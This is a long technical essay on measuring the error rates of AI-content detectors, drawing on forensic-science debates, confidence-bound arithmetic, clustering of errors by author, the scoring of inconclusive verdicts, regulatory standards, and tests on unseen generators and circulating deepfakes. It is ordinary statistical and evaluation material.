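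The Justice Department also accused PCAST of overlooking many relevant studies. PCAST went through more than 400 papers that respondents had cited, most of which it had already reviewed, and the department eventually said it had no further studies to offer. Fingerprint specialists worried that black-box studies would take money from the development of objective methods. PCAST agreed that objective methods were the better investment once a discipline had measured its error rate.

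In January 2021 the Justice Department returned to the dispute, arguing that examiners compare features by eye and do not measure them, that there is no single scientifically recognised way to validate a method, and that no single error rate applies to all laboratories, examiners and cases. The first argument doesn't apply to detectors, which output numbers, but the last one does. The observed rates in the two fingerprint studies differ by a factor of 25, and a text detector's FPR varies with the genre and the writer. This variation is a reason to measure a rate for each kind of item that matters, and it doesn't excuse a vendor who has measured none.

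PCAST let laboratories validate objective methods, such as the analysis of one person's DNA, one step at a time. Detectors also follow a fixed procedure, but many are neural networks whose steps testers cannot check separately, so black-box testing suits them too. However, a detector normally gives the same item the same score every time, so testers need more items rather than repeated runs to gain evidence.

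### How many items a low error rate requires

Suppose a detector makes no errors on *n* independent human-made items. If its true FPR is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* for all but the smallest tests. With no errors in 100 items, the bound is 3.0%. With no errors in 10 items, 3/*n* gives 30%, but the exact bound is 26%.

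To show that an FPR is below 0.5%, a tester therefore needs about 600 human-made items without a single false flag. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Each false flag raises the number:

| False flags in the test | Items needed to show FPR below 1% | Below 0.5% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 950 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 1,260 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 2,100 | 10,500 |

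A tester should allow for some errors when choosing a sample size. A detector with a true FPR of 0.25% meets a 0.5% limit, but it would get through 600 items without a false flag only 22% of the time, so a test of that size would usually fail to show this. About 4,000 items would raise the chance of showing it to roughly 80%.

The 95% upper bound means that if the true error rate were above it, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound, which would require an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test. The forensic-statistics blog for-sci-law criticised PCAST for wording that confuses the two meanings.

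In Jabarian and Imas's study, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages at the higher thresholds. This puts the upper bound on its false positive rate (FPR) at 0.15%, well within a 0.5% cap. GPTZero's measured FPR of 0.7% meets a 1% cap, but its upper bound of about 1.1% does not. The evidence for single genres is much weaker, since a detector that flagged none of the 100 restaurant reviews could still have an FPR of 3%. Testing the study's strictest cap, 0.01%, would take about 30,000 passages.

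Small samples also make thresholds unreliable. If a tester uses 100 human-made items to set a threshold for an FPR of 1%, the threshold depends on the one or two highest scores, and its true FPR could be as high as about 4.7%.

The true positive rate (TPR) needs a lower bound because the risk is overstating it. A detector that catches 80 of 100 AI-made essays has a lower 95% bound of about 72%. Catching 800 of 1,000 raises the bound to about 78%. Testers who report a separate TPR for each generator need enough items from each one.

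All these bounds assume that the test items are a random sample of what the detector will face in use. They fail when someone searches for items that get past the detector, which is normal for a misuse classifier.

### Repeated items from one author

The arithmetic also holds only if the detector's errors on different items are independent. Errors on several texts by one author are not, because a detector that misjudges a person's style once will probably misjudge it again.

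Forensic errors cluster in a similar way. In the Ames Laboratory's study, 5 of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021) reports that in a later study of 173 firearms examiners, 13 made 54 of the 112 clear errors. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) analysed the later study with a model that lets each examiner have a different error rate. For bullets, it estimated an FPR of 0.656%, with a 95% interval from 0.305% to 1.42%. Treating the roughly 2,900 comparisons of bullets from different guns as independent would have given a narrower interval, roughly 0.4% to 1%.

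Statisticians measure the loss of information with a design effect. If each author contributes *m* texts, and the errors on two texts by the same author have a correlation of *ρ*, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Dividing the number of texts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent texts that would carry as much information. If a detector's overall FPR is 1%, even a correlation of 0.2 means that an honest student with one flagged essay has a 21% chance of a flag on the next.

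Suppose a tester collects 3,000 texts by 100 authors, 30 from each. If the detector's errors on texts by the same author have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 3,000 texts provide about as much evidence as 440 independent ones. If the detector flags none of them, the upper bound on its FPR is about 0.7%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent texts.

| Authors | Texts from each | Total texts | Effective sample size | Upper bound after no false flags |
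|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 2,140 | 0.14% |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 440 | 0.68% |
| 100 | 300 | 30,000 | 490 | 0.61% |

Collecting ten times as many texts from the same 100 authors barely helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of authors divided by the correlation, which is 500 here. The design effect is only a rough guide when errors are very rare, but it shows that a large number of texts can provide much less evidence than their count suggests if they come from few people.

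Testers rarely know beforehand how correlated a detector's errors are across texts by the same author, and a detector with a low false positive rate produces too few false flags to estimate this well. It is safest to collect one text from each author. A tester who has several texts per author can use a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples authors, keeping all of each author's texts together, and measures how much the error rate varies. This method fails if the test produced no errors, because every resample then has an error rate of zero.

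AI-made items can cluster as well. The tens of thousands of rewritten abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's study all derive from the same 4,000 originals, so they include far fewer independent items.

Correlation also matters when a school confirms a flag with a second detector. The Justice Department suggested multiplying two fingerprint examiners' error rates when the second verifies the first's match. PCAST answered that a difficult comparison may mislead both examiners, so only a test of the combined procedure can establish its error rate. If two detectors each have an FPR of 1%, multiplying the rates implies that both will flag 0.01% of human-written essays. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both will flag about 0.21%, which is 21 times as many.

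### Answers of "inconclusive"

Firearms examiners may call a comparison inconclusive, and some detectors return verdicts such as "Mixed" or "Uncertain". The rule for scoring these answers can change an error rate more than any difference between methods. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, set out four rules. The Ames Laboratory's examiners made 2,178 comparisons of ammunition from different guns, with 1,421 correct eliminations, 22 false matches and 735 inconclusive answers, and the four rules give these rates:

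| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 22 ÷ 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave them out | 22 ÷ 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count each as half an error | 389.5 ÷ 2,178 | 17.9% |
| Count them as errors | 757 ÷ 2,178 | 34.8% |

The FBI fingerprint study and the later bullet study counted inconclusive answers as correct, which gives the lowest error rate. PCAST wanted to leave them out, because the evidence that reaches a jury usually comes from a conclusive examination. It gave the example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. The method's error rate is 1% if all tests count, although every conclusive answer is wrong.

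Luby and Kadane found a real case almost as extreme. Some examiners in the bullet study never ruled out a gun on the basis of fine individual marks, perhaps because their laboratories forbid it without the gun itself. On bullets from different guns, this group's FPR was 0.4% when inconclusive answers were counted as correct and 100% when they were left out.

Researchers still disagree about whether an "inconclusive" answer can be an error. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, argued that such answers are neither correct nor incorrect. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that they can be errors when the material clearly supports a conclusion. They examined a 2023 proficiency test in which none of the questioned bullets came from the reference gun. The testing company accepted both elimination and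 "inconclusive" as correct. On the three difficult bullets, examiners declared a match in 161 of 840 answers (19%) and answered "inconclusive" in 407. Excluding the inconclusive answers raises the false positive rate to 37%.

Luby and Kadane propose a compromise between these positions. They imagine eight examiners who judge the same four items and call a quarter of the comparisons inconclusive. The cause is the examiners if two of them give that answer every time and the others never do, and it is the item if all eight give that answer only for the same one. Real results fall in between, so they compare how much inconclusive answers vary between examiners and between items, and treat the share attributed to examiners as potential errors. A tester could do the same with several detectors. If none of them gives a verdict on an essay, the essay is probably hard to classify, but a detector that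 often gives no verdict when the others answer correctly is probably weak.

In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024), Swofford, Lund and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommend assessing separately whether the examiner followed the method and how well the method distinguishes matching from non-matching items. An inconclusive answer can be the proper result of following a method that distinguishes poorly. In Forensic Magazine's *How to Handle Inconclusive Decisions and Error Rates*, Lund adds that a single error rate is suitable only if all cases seem equally hard and experts must answer yes or no. Detector scores rarely meet either condition.

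NIST had already encountered the problem when testing software. From 2016 to 2020 it ran the Media Forensics Challenge, a yearly evaluation of systems that detect manipulated images and video. *Media Forensics Challenge Evaluation Overview* (Guan and Fiscus, 2020) describes the challenge's "opt-in" scoring, which was meant to avoid penalising systems for declining to respond.

An invented example shows the effect of each choice. A detector checks 1,000 human-written essays and calls 5 AI-made, 695 human-made and 300 uncertain. It also checks 1,000 AI-made essays and calls 600 AI-made, 100 human-made and 300 uncertain.

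| Treatment of "uncertain" | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 0.7% | 86% |
| Count as not flagged | 0.5% | 60% |
| Count as flagged | 30.5% | 90% |
| Count as a wrong answer | 30.5% | 60% |

How to treat an uncertain verdict depends on what users do with it. If a school ignores it, the verdict has the same effect as no flag, so the second row applies. If the school investigates every uncertain essay, the third row applies.

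Leaving out the uncertain verdicts can be fair to a detector that declines items it can't judge reliably, but readers then also need the response rate, which is 70% here. Otherwise a developer can improve the figures by making the detector decline more of the hard items. Leaving out these verdicts can also distort the FPR. If the detector were uncertain about 600 of the human-written essays and still flagged 5, its FPR among answered items would rise from 0.7% to 1.25%, although it flagged no more essays. To work out what share of flags is wrong, an institution needs rates over all items. The simplest solution is to publish all six counts, so that readers can apply whichever rule fits their use.

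### What courts and regulators require of accuracy claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case in April 2025 against Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI. According to a Federal Register notice (2025), Workado advertised its text detector as over 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged that Workado or its suppliers had trained or tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, and that independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content. Workado settled, so no court ruled on these allegations.

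The FTC approved its final order against Workado on August 28, 2025 (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*). Any claim Workado makes about an AI detector's effectiveness must not be misleading, and the company must already have competent and reliable evidence for it. Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. The order binds only Workado, but the FTC based its complaint on the general US ban on deceptive business practices, which also applies to other vendors.

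The order does not specify how much testing is enough. In its client note *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring writes that the standard of evidence for claims about AI performance is still developing and expects it to include information about how a company trained and tested its model.

Buyers would have learned little even from an honest figure of 98% accuracy. On a test that is half AI-made, a detector with an FPR of 0% and a TPR of 96% is 98% accurate, and so is one with an FPR of 4% and a TPR of 100%. The second is far more dangerous for a teacher to use, because it wrongly flags 4% of human-written work. If 5% of essays are AI-made, a program that never flags anything is 95% accurate.

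US federal courts test the reliability of expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, judges should ordinarily consider a technique's known or potential rate of error, as *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* notes. An expert who relies on a detector's score should therefore expect questions about the detector's error rate.

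A proposed Rule 707 would extend the same standard to machine-generated evidence. According to Stone's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence*, a party would have to show that the output is based on sufficient facts or data and comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the system applied them reliably to the facts of the case.

The proposal has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports two hearings and more than 70 written comments. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, and in June the Standing Committee above it sent the rule back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association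 called the rule redundant, and that the advisory committee planned a small conference on it for autumn 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version can take effect for more than three years. For now, a party that wants to use a detector's score in federal court must meet the existing rules.

### What a report must state

PCAST's criteria for a validation study go beyond sample size. The items must resemble those in real cases, and the people being tested must not know the answers. The researchers must fix the design in advance, have no stake in the outcome, and release their data and results for others to check. PCAST also wanted separate groups to reach similar conclusions before anyone relied on a method.

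The checklist below combines these criteria with the statistical requirements for detectors. The entries on the right come from a hypothetical test at a university.

| A report must state | Example |
|---|---|
| The detector's version and settings, and the date of the test | Version 4.1, default settings, 2 November 2026 |
| The threshold and how the tester chose it | 0.80, fixed beforehand on separate essays |
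| What counts as AI-made | Text that a generator drafted; grammar correction is allowed and has its own test group |
| The number and origin of human-made items, and the number of authors | 3,000 essays that 3,000 students wrote under supervision in 2026 |
| False flags, FPR and upper 95% bound | 4 of 3,000, which is 0.13%, with a bound of 0.31% |
| The same figures for each group at particular risk | Non-native English speakers: 2 of 600, which is 0.33%, with a bound of 1.05% |
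| Each generator, its release date and the number of items from it | Generator A, September 2026, 500 essays |
| TPR for each generator, with a lower 95% bound | 450 of 500, which is 90%, with a bound of 87% |
| Inconclusive answers in each group, and the scoring rule | 40 human-made and 25 AI-made, all scored as not flagged |
| The expected share of wrong flags at a stated base rate | With 5% AI-made essays: 3% at the observed FPR, 6% at its upper bound |
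| Alterations to the items, and any attempts at evasion | Plain text without alterations; no test of evasion |
| Who ran and paid for the test, and what the vendor saw | The university ran and paid for it; the vendor saw no items |
| The date of the test plan, and any items that the tester removed later | Plan published on 1 October 2026; no removals |
| Where others can check the results | Public file with the score and verdict for every item |

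## Building a test from generators the detector has not seen

A detector usually does best on output from the generators its developers used, so a useful test also needs output from other generators. It needs human-made items too, and certainty about which items are which. A tester can assemble this material in seven steps:

1. Record the detector's version and settings, fix its threshold, and find out when its training data ended and which generators contributed to it.
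2. List the generators that people use for this kind of material, including any released since the detector's last update.
3. Collect human-made items of certain origin, with enough from each group of people whom a false flag could harm.
4. Have the generators produce counterparts to the human-made items, on the same subjects and of the same length or size.
5. Put all items through the same file format, compression and resizing.
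6. Check whether a program that sees only irrelevant features, such as file size or length, can tell the AI-made items from the human-made ones.
7. Score everything once, then report the TPR for each generator and the FPR for each group of people.

### Degrees of "unseen"

A generator can be new to a detector in three ways. It can be a newer version of a generator the detector was trained on, as GPT-5 was for detectors trained on OpenAI's earlier models. It can belong to a new family, such as another company's models. Or it can use a new technique. Until about 2021, the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Most later ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step.

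Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) describe in *Fake or JPEG?* how the change from GANs to diffusion models affected detectors. GANs leave a regular, grid-like pattern in their images, and detectors that had learned this pattern could also recognise images from GANs that were not in their training data. These detectors did poorly on diffusion images, whose traces are different and vary more between generators.

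A generator's name is a poor guide to how new it is to a detector. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium sounds like an update of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but it uses a different kind of network to remove noise. A model from a company the detector has not seen can also write like a model it was trained on. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked several frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to name the company behind texts by 34 generators. Three of them attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training its models on Claude's output, which would explain the resemblance. A detector trained on Claude might therefore detect Kimi K3's texts easily, even if it was never trained on a Moonshot model.

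Testers should record each generator's maker, release date and technique. Where possible, they should also measure how much its output differs from the detector's training material, as Nakajima and Mizuno did with word frequencies.

### Three designs

In the oldest design, researchers train a detector on images from one generator, test it on images from every generator in the dataset, and repeat this for each generator. GenImage, a large dataset of real and AI-made images used this way, contains output from seven diffusion models and one GAN. Grommelt and colleagues reproduced the published results, which were nearly perfect when the training and test images came from the same generator and poor for most other pairings. In a variant that is closer to what developers do, researchers train on seven generators and test on the eighth.

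Because the real images come from the same source throughout, this design can show which generators are similar for detection purposes. It can also make a generator seem less familiar to the detector than it is. GenImage includes both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, so a detector trained on one has practically seen the other, and a tester should hold out both together. Researchers also know all eight generators when they design their detectors, so even a held-out generator can influence their choices.

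A date split avoids that problem by training detectors on generators released before a cutoff date and testing them on generators released afterwards. AI-GenBench, as *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* describes it, does this repeatedly, moving the cutoff forward each time. This imitates the position of a developer who released a detector on the cutoff date. Several cutoffs are better than one because, as Nakajima and Mizuno found, most new generator versions may cause no trouble while one may make detection collapse. The human-made training items must also predate the cutoff, as must the training data of any general-purpose model the detector is built on.

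A tester who buys a detector cannot retrain it, but can still use a date split by testing a frozen version on generators released after it. BitMind's *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* instead compares successive snapshots of the company's own detector on generators that were absent from an older snapshot's training data. The AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. The newer snapshots may have trained on output from those generators, so the gain should be described as the value of updating a detector, not as evidence of how well any snapshot handles a generator it has not seen.

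Testers can also collect items that people are sharing online. These items include the compression, cropping, captions and mix of subjects found in the material a detector will be used on. But testers usually do not know which generator made an item, and sometimes cannot be sure that it was AI-generated.

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out one generator at a time | How much an individual generator's novelty costs, with other conditions equal | How the detector will handle a technique that nobody included |
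| Train up to a date, test on what came later | What a developer would have experienced after release | Whether the later generators or other changes in the same period caused a fall |
| Collect items in circulation | Error rates for one source of material, with its usual processing and subjects | Why the detector failed |

### Shortcuts and matched pairs

A detector can score well in any of these designs without recognising AI output. If every AI-made image in a dataset has one file format and every real image has another, the detector can tell them apart by format alone. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

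Grommelt and colleagues found that in six common image datasets, the real images were mostly JPEG files, which discard some detail, while the AI-made ones were PNG files, which keep all of it. To test whether detectors relied on this difference, the researchers compressed GenImage's AI-made images as JPEGs. Detectors trained on GenImage then classified many of them as real. But this could have happened because compression destroyed the generators' traces, so the researchers also compressed real photographs, which have no such traces.

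The detector in this second experiment was trained on GenImage's real images and images generated by Midjourney. It wrongly flagged 19.6% of the uncompressed real photographs. That rate fell to 5.2% after JPEG compression at quality 95, 0.05% at quality 80, and zero at quality 60. Compression alone was therefore enough to make the detector classify a photograph as real.

Image size was another shortcut. GenImage's generators produce squares of fixed sizes, while its real images vary. A detector trained on output from BigGAN, which makes 128 by 128 pixel images, was accurate on most real images but did poorly on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels.

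When Grommelt and colleagues removed both biases from the training data, the average accuracy of two detectors on unseen generators rose by more than 11 percentage points. A biased dataset can therefore make a detector score well on familiar generators while keeping it from learning traces that also appear in images from others. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) discusses the same JPEG bias and averages its results separately for datasets with compressed and uncompressed real images, a useful check for testers who cannot rebuild a dataset.

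Detectors can use dates in a text as a shortcut. Desai and colleagues asked frontier models to explain their verdicts, and in 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date placed the text before modern AI. They then changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents that mentioned years. For Opus 5.5 and two other leading models, at most four verdicts changed, no more than when the same question was repeated. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, changed 30 of its verdicts on whether the ideas came from an AI system, 29 of them to "AI". Changing one suspicious feature while keeping everything else the same is a good way to test whether a detector depends on it.

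Matched pairs remove most shortcuts. For each human-made item, the tester has a generator make a counterpart with the same subject, genre and length, then saves both in the same format and at the same size. A detector then cannot succeed by noticing that the AI-made essays are all about climate change or that the real photographs are all wide. Jabarian and Imas matched topic and length in this way, and Nakajima and Mizuno had generators rewrite the same human abstracts.

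### A new generator with the subjects held constant

In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) used counterparts of this kind to measure how a new generator affects detectors of AI-made art. They trained five detectors on 105,000 images in ten art styles. A third of the images were human artworks, a third came from the generator Latent Diffusion, and a third came from Stable Diffusion 2.1. They chose each detector's threshold on separate images and kept it fixed.

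For the new test, they set aside 10,000 human artworks that the detectors had not trained on. A program described each one in words, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium made a new image from the description, the title and the style. Any fall in detection was therefore unlikely to come from a change of subject. The table compares this test with an ordinary one on the two generators used in training:

| Detector | TPR, generators in training | TPR, new generator | FPR, ordinary test | FPR, new test | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, new test |
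|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.7% | 56.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 97.3% | 55.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 94.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 46.2% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-18 | 92.9% | 41.9% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The detectors missed between 43% and 58% of the new images, but falsely flagged human artworks about as often as before. Thakur and colleagues mainly report balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of human artworks correctly passed, which fell by 21 to 26 percentage points. Because the share of human artworks correctly passed barely changed, the TPR fell by about twice as much, 42 to 51 points.

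Results also varied by style. Averaged over the five detectors, the TPR on the new generator was 75.8% for Ukiyo-e and 33.7% for Realism. A test with only Ukiyo-e images would have made the detectors look fairly effective.

CLIP ViT-L/14 still ranked the new images well, with an AUC of 0.97, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of them. But when a generator first appears, nobody has the labelled images needed to choose that threshold.

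Each of these simple detectors added one trained layer to an existing image-recognition network that was left unchanged. The training included no compressed or cropped copies, which developers often add to make detectors more robust, so commercial products may have performed better. The pairs also matched more closely in content than in file properties. The generator made every image at 768 by 768 pixels, while the artworks came from an existing collection, so resizing could have left different traces in the two groups.

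### Deepfake-Eval-2024: material in circulation

The best-known test on circulating material produced much larger falls. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected images, video and audio that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly AI-made. Most came through TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit service that checked suspicious media, first for journalists and fact-checkers and later for the public. Users submitted links or files, or tagged a bot on X. The dataset also includes posts that Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, had marked as possibly manipulated.

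The collection held 2,036 videos (45 hours), 1,820 audio recordings (56.5 hours) and 1,975 images after the removal of duplicates and of images and videos without realistic faces. The items came from 88 websites, and the video and audio covered 52 languages, though 78.7% was in English. Seven people labelled the items by looking for the original source, consulting fact-checkers and searching for signs of manipulation, such as lips that did not match the sound. They excluded items they could not classify.

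Chandra and colleagues then ran nine published detectors on the collection, three for each medium, and compared their AUCs with those on the detectors' original test sets. They report that AUC fell on average by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A 50% fall from a perfect AUC of 1 gives 0.5, which is no better than guessing. For video, the paper's results for the individual detectors imply a fall of about 41%, not 50%, but those detectors still performed close to chance.

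The researchers also retrained the published detectors on 60% of the collection, tested them on the other 40%, and evaluated 22 commercial models from seven companies that had not seen the data:

| Material | Average AUC on original tests | Average AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best accuracy after retraining | Accuracy of the leading commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 75% | 78% |
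| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 63% | 82% |

The 63% for retrained image detectors is almost worthless, because the detector that reached it labeled every image fake, and 61% of the images were fake. (The paper gives 69% for a different image detector in another table, but 58% in a supplementary table.) The commercial image model was far more useful. It caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake, which implies an FPR of roughly 1%.

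Chandra and colleagues conclude that no commercial model matched human forensic analysts, whose accuracy they estimate at 90% or more. But they did not test the analysts on items with known answers. They based the estimate on how often the team's leader disagreed with the other labellers on a 10% sample, which was 6.6% for video, 7.9% for audio and 9% for images. Labellers who share a method can agree and still be wrong. Most of the disagreements were over whether an item should count as "unknown", and disagreements between "real" and "fake" were at most 2.1%. The comparison is weakest for audio, because the team labelled some recordings fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed, which favours commercial detectors.

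### How much of the fall came from newer generators

A new generator does not change the score a frozen detector gives a real item, which is why the FPR hardly moved in the AI-art test. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, the nine published detectors flagged between 22% and 100% of the real items. Newer generators cannot have caused those errors, but the real items had passed through social media, many were in languages absent from the detectors' training data, and users had picked them out because they looked or sounded suspicious.

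The error analysis by Chandra and colleagues gives some idea of what else contributed. Two of the published video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models than on other videos. Retraining reduced this gap to 5.4%, so the unfamiliar technique probably did cause part of the fall. Other problems had little to do with how new the generator was:

- The video detectors were 31% less accurate when only some of the faces in a video were fake.
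- Retrained audio detectors were 7.2% less accurate on languages other than English and 17.9% less accurate on clips with background music. Music also made them miss many more fakes.
- Retrained image detectors were 9% less accurate on images with text laid over them.

These features don't explain most of the errors. Music was present in about a third of the audio errors, and text in only 5% of the image errors.

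Nobody can tell from these data how much of the fall each change caused, because the generator, language, compression and source all changed at once. A crossed test could separate the effects of the generator and of posting on social media. The tester would take fakes from an older and a newer generator and score each one before and after posting it. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the older generator's fakes before posting and 70% afterwards, and 60% and 40% of the newer generator's. Detection is then 35 points lower for the newer generator before posting and 30 points lower afterwards, while posting lowers detection by 25 points for the older generator and 20 for the newer one. Adding real items and repeating the test in another language would separate the remaining causes.

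Poor tuning also played a part in the original results. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) retested one of the simplest detectors that Chandra and colleagues had retrained, a standard image-recognition network with a small classifier on top. They used the same split of 1,161 training images and 789 test images, but tried many more training settings and adjusted the whole network. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81%, one point below the leading commercial model. During tuning, the same network scored from 61% to 85% depending on the settings. A freely available detector can therefore score low because nobody spent much effort tuning it.

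The result also suggests that about a thousand labelled images can correct much of the mismatch between a detector and a new source. However, the training and test images came from the same collection, so the detector was not tested on an unseen source. Image size and video length could also have served as shortcuts. The most common size was 1,200 by 1,200 pixels for fake images and 1,024 by 1,024 for real ones, and fake videos were on average about a third shorter than real ones.

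Castaneda and colleagues add that their best detector caught more than 30% of the fakes with no false positives, and suggest that a platform could remove images flagged at that threshold without human review. But the test contained only about 300 real images, so the upper 95% bound on the false positive rate is about 1%. The bound would be higher if it accounted for the threshold having been chosen on the test images. At a 1% rate, a platform that checks a million real images a day could wrongly remove up to 10,000 of them.

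Even a difficult collection eventually stops being a test of unseen generators. A 2026 version of BitMind's detector reached an AUC of 0.915 on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 images and 0.822 on the videos, slightly above the best commercial results from 2024. By then the fakes were about two years old, and a recent detector's training data probably included many similar ones.

### Finding items that people certainly made

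AI-made items are easy to label if the tester generates them. Human-made items are harder to label, so for text, testers usually use documents from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Such collections can still contain machine-made text. Desai and colleagues began with 11,689 documents that their sources described as fully human, but kept only 9,687 (83%) for measuring false positives. They excluded spam that seemed to be machine-translated, old web pages with AI-written summaries added later, and all non-English documents, which might have involved machine translation. The resulting false positive rates are more trustworthy but apply only to English.

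Testers also need some recent writing by people who worked under supervision or whose saved drafts show how the text developed. Before they see the detector's scores, they should decide which samples, if any, to exclude.

Unpublished archives also have the advantage of being absent from the public web data on which AI models train. For a different experiment, on identifying who wrote anonymous texts, Desai and colleagues used 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 people had written for a machine learning conference in 2020 and that had never been public. Only one of the researchers, who had helped to run the conference, had access to the reviews, with approval from an ethics board. A university could measure a detector's FPR in a similar way, using an archive of old exam essays.

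The best evidence that a photograph is genuine is the original camera file, ideally with signed metadata, from a photographer who can vouch for it. The next best option is to trace the image to a reliable publisher, which Chandra and colleagues did where they could. Otherwise, they called an image fake if it showed at least three typical signs of AI, such as waxy skin, malformed fingers or misspelled signs. An excellent fake with no known source would show none of these, so the labellers would mark it "unknown" and exclude it. The remaining fakes are therefore likely to be easier to spot than those people encounter.

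### Error rates for different groups of people

An overall FPR can hide a high rate in one group. Desai and colleagues' corpus includes 657 essays by English learners. If a detector flagged 5% of those essays and none of the other trusted texts, its overall FPR would be only 0.3%. Park, Jeong and Kim's results for non-native writers show that this risk is real.

Pangram 4.1, the newest version of the detector in this study, flagged none of the 9,687 trusted texts. If the texts are independent, the upper 95% bound on its false positive rate is about 0.03% for the whole set. For the English learners alone, the bound is about 0.5%, assuming that all their essays were in the trusted set. That is reassuring, but the bound is about 15 times higher than for the whole set, and it covers only one kind of essay by one kind of learner.

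Comparing two groups takes more texts than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between FPRs of 1% and 3%, a tester needs about 770 independent texts from each group. For a difference between 0.5% and 1%, the tester needs about 4,700 from each. The groups should also write on the same assignments under the same conditions. Otherwise, a difference that seems to come from the writers' first language may come from the topic or length of the texts.

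Finding no difference between groups means little when a detector hardly works. Chandra and colleagues found no significant link between skin colour and accuracy on images, but they note that the image detectors were so inaccurate overall that a difference would have been hard to see. Testers should look for gaps between groups in the detectors they might use, at the threshold they intend to set.

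### Items newer than every detector

The study by Desai and colleagues is strong evidence that some detection still works. They gave frontier models one document at a time, with no special training, and simply asked who had written it. Across 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and falsely flagged one of the 9,687 trusted human texts. Pangram 4.1 also caught 97%, with no false flags.

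Newer general-purpose models are much better at detecting AI-written prose. On a sample of 860 documents, whose ideas and prose each came from a person or an AI system, average accuracy in judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. This average gives the four combinations equal weight, although one had only 50 documents. Results were weaker on human text that AI had rewritten or polished, the same kind of text that caused the collapses in Nakajima and Mizuno's study. The best models recognised about 80% of those cases. The averages are also weak evidence of how well models handle deliberate evasion, which needs a separate kind of test.

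The datasets were public, so the frontier models might have trained on them and learned the answers. Testing on material from after a model's stated training cutoff does not fully rule this out. Desai and colleagues explain that the cutoff usually applies only to the first stage of training, and developers may add newer data in later stages. Only material published after a model's release is certain to be new to it. For a commercial detector that its maker updates without notice, the relevant date is the release date of the version being tested.

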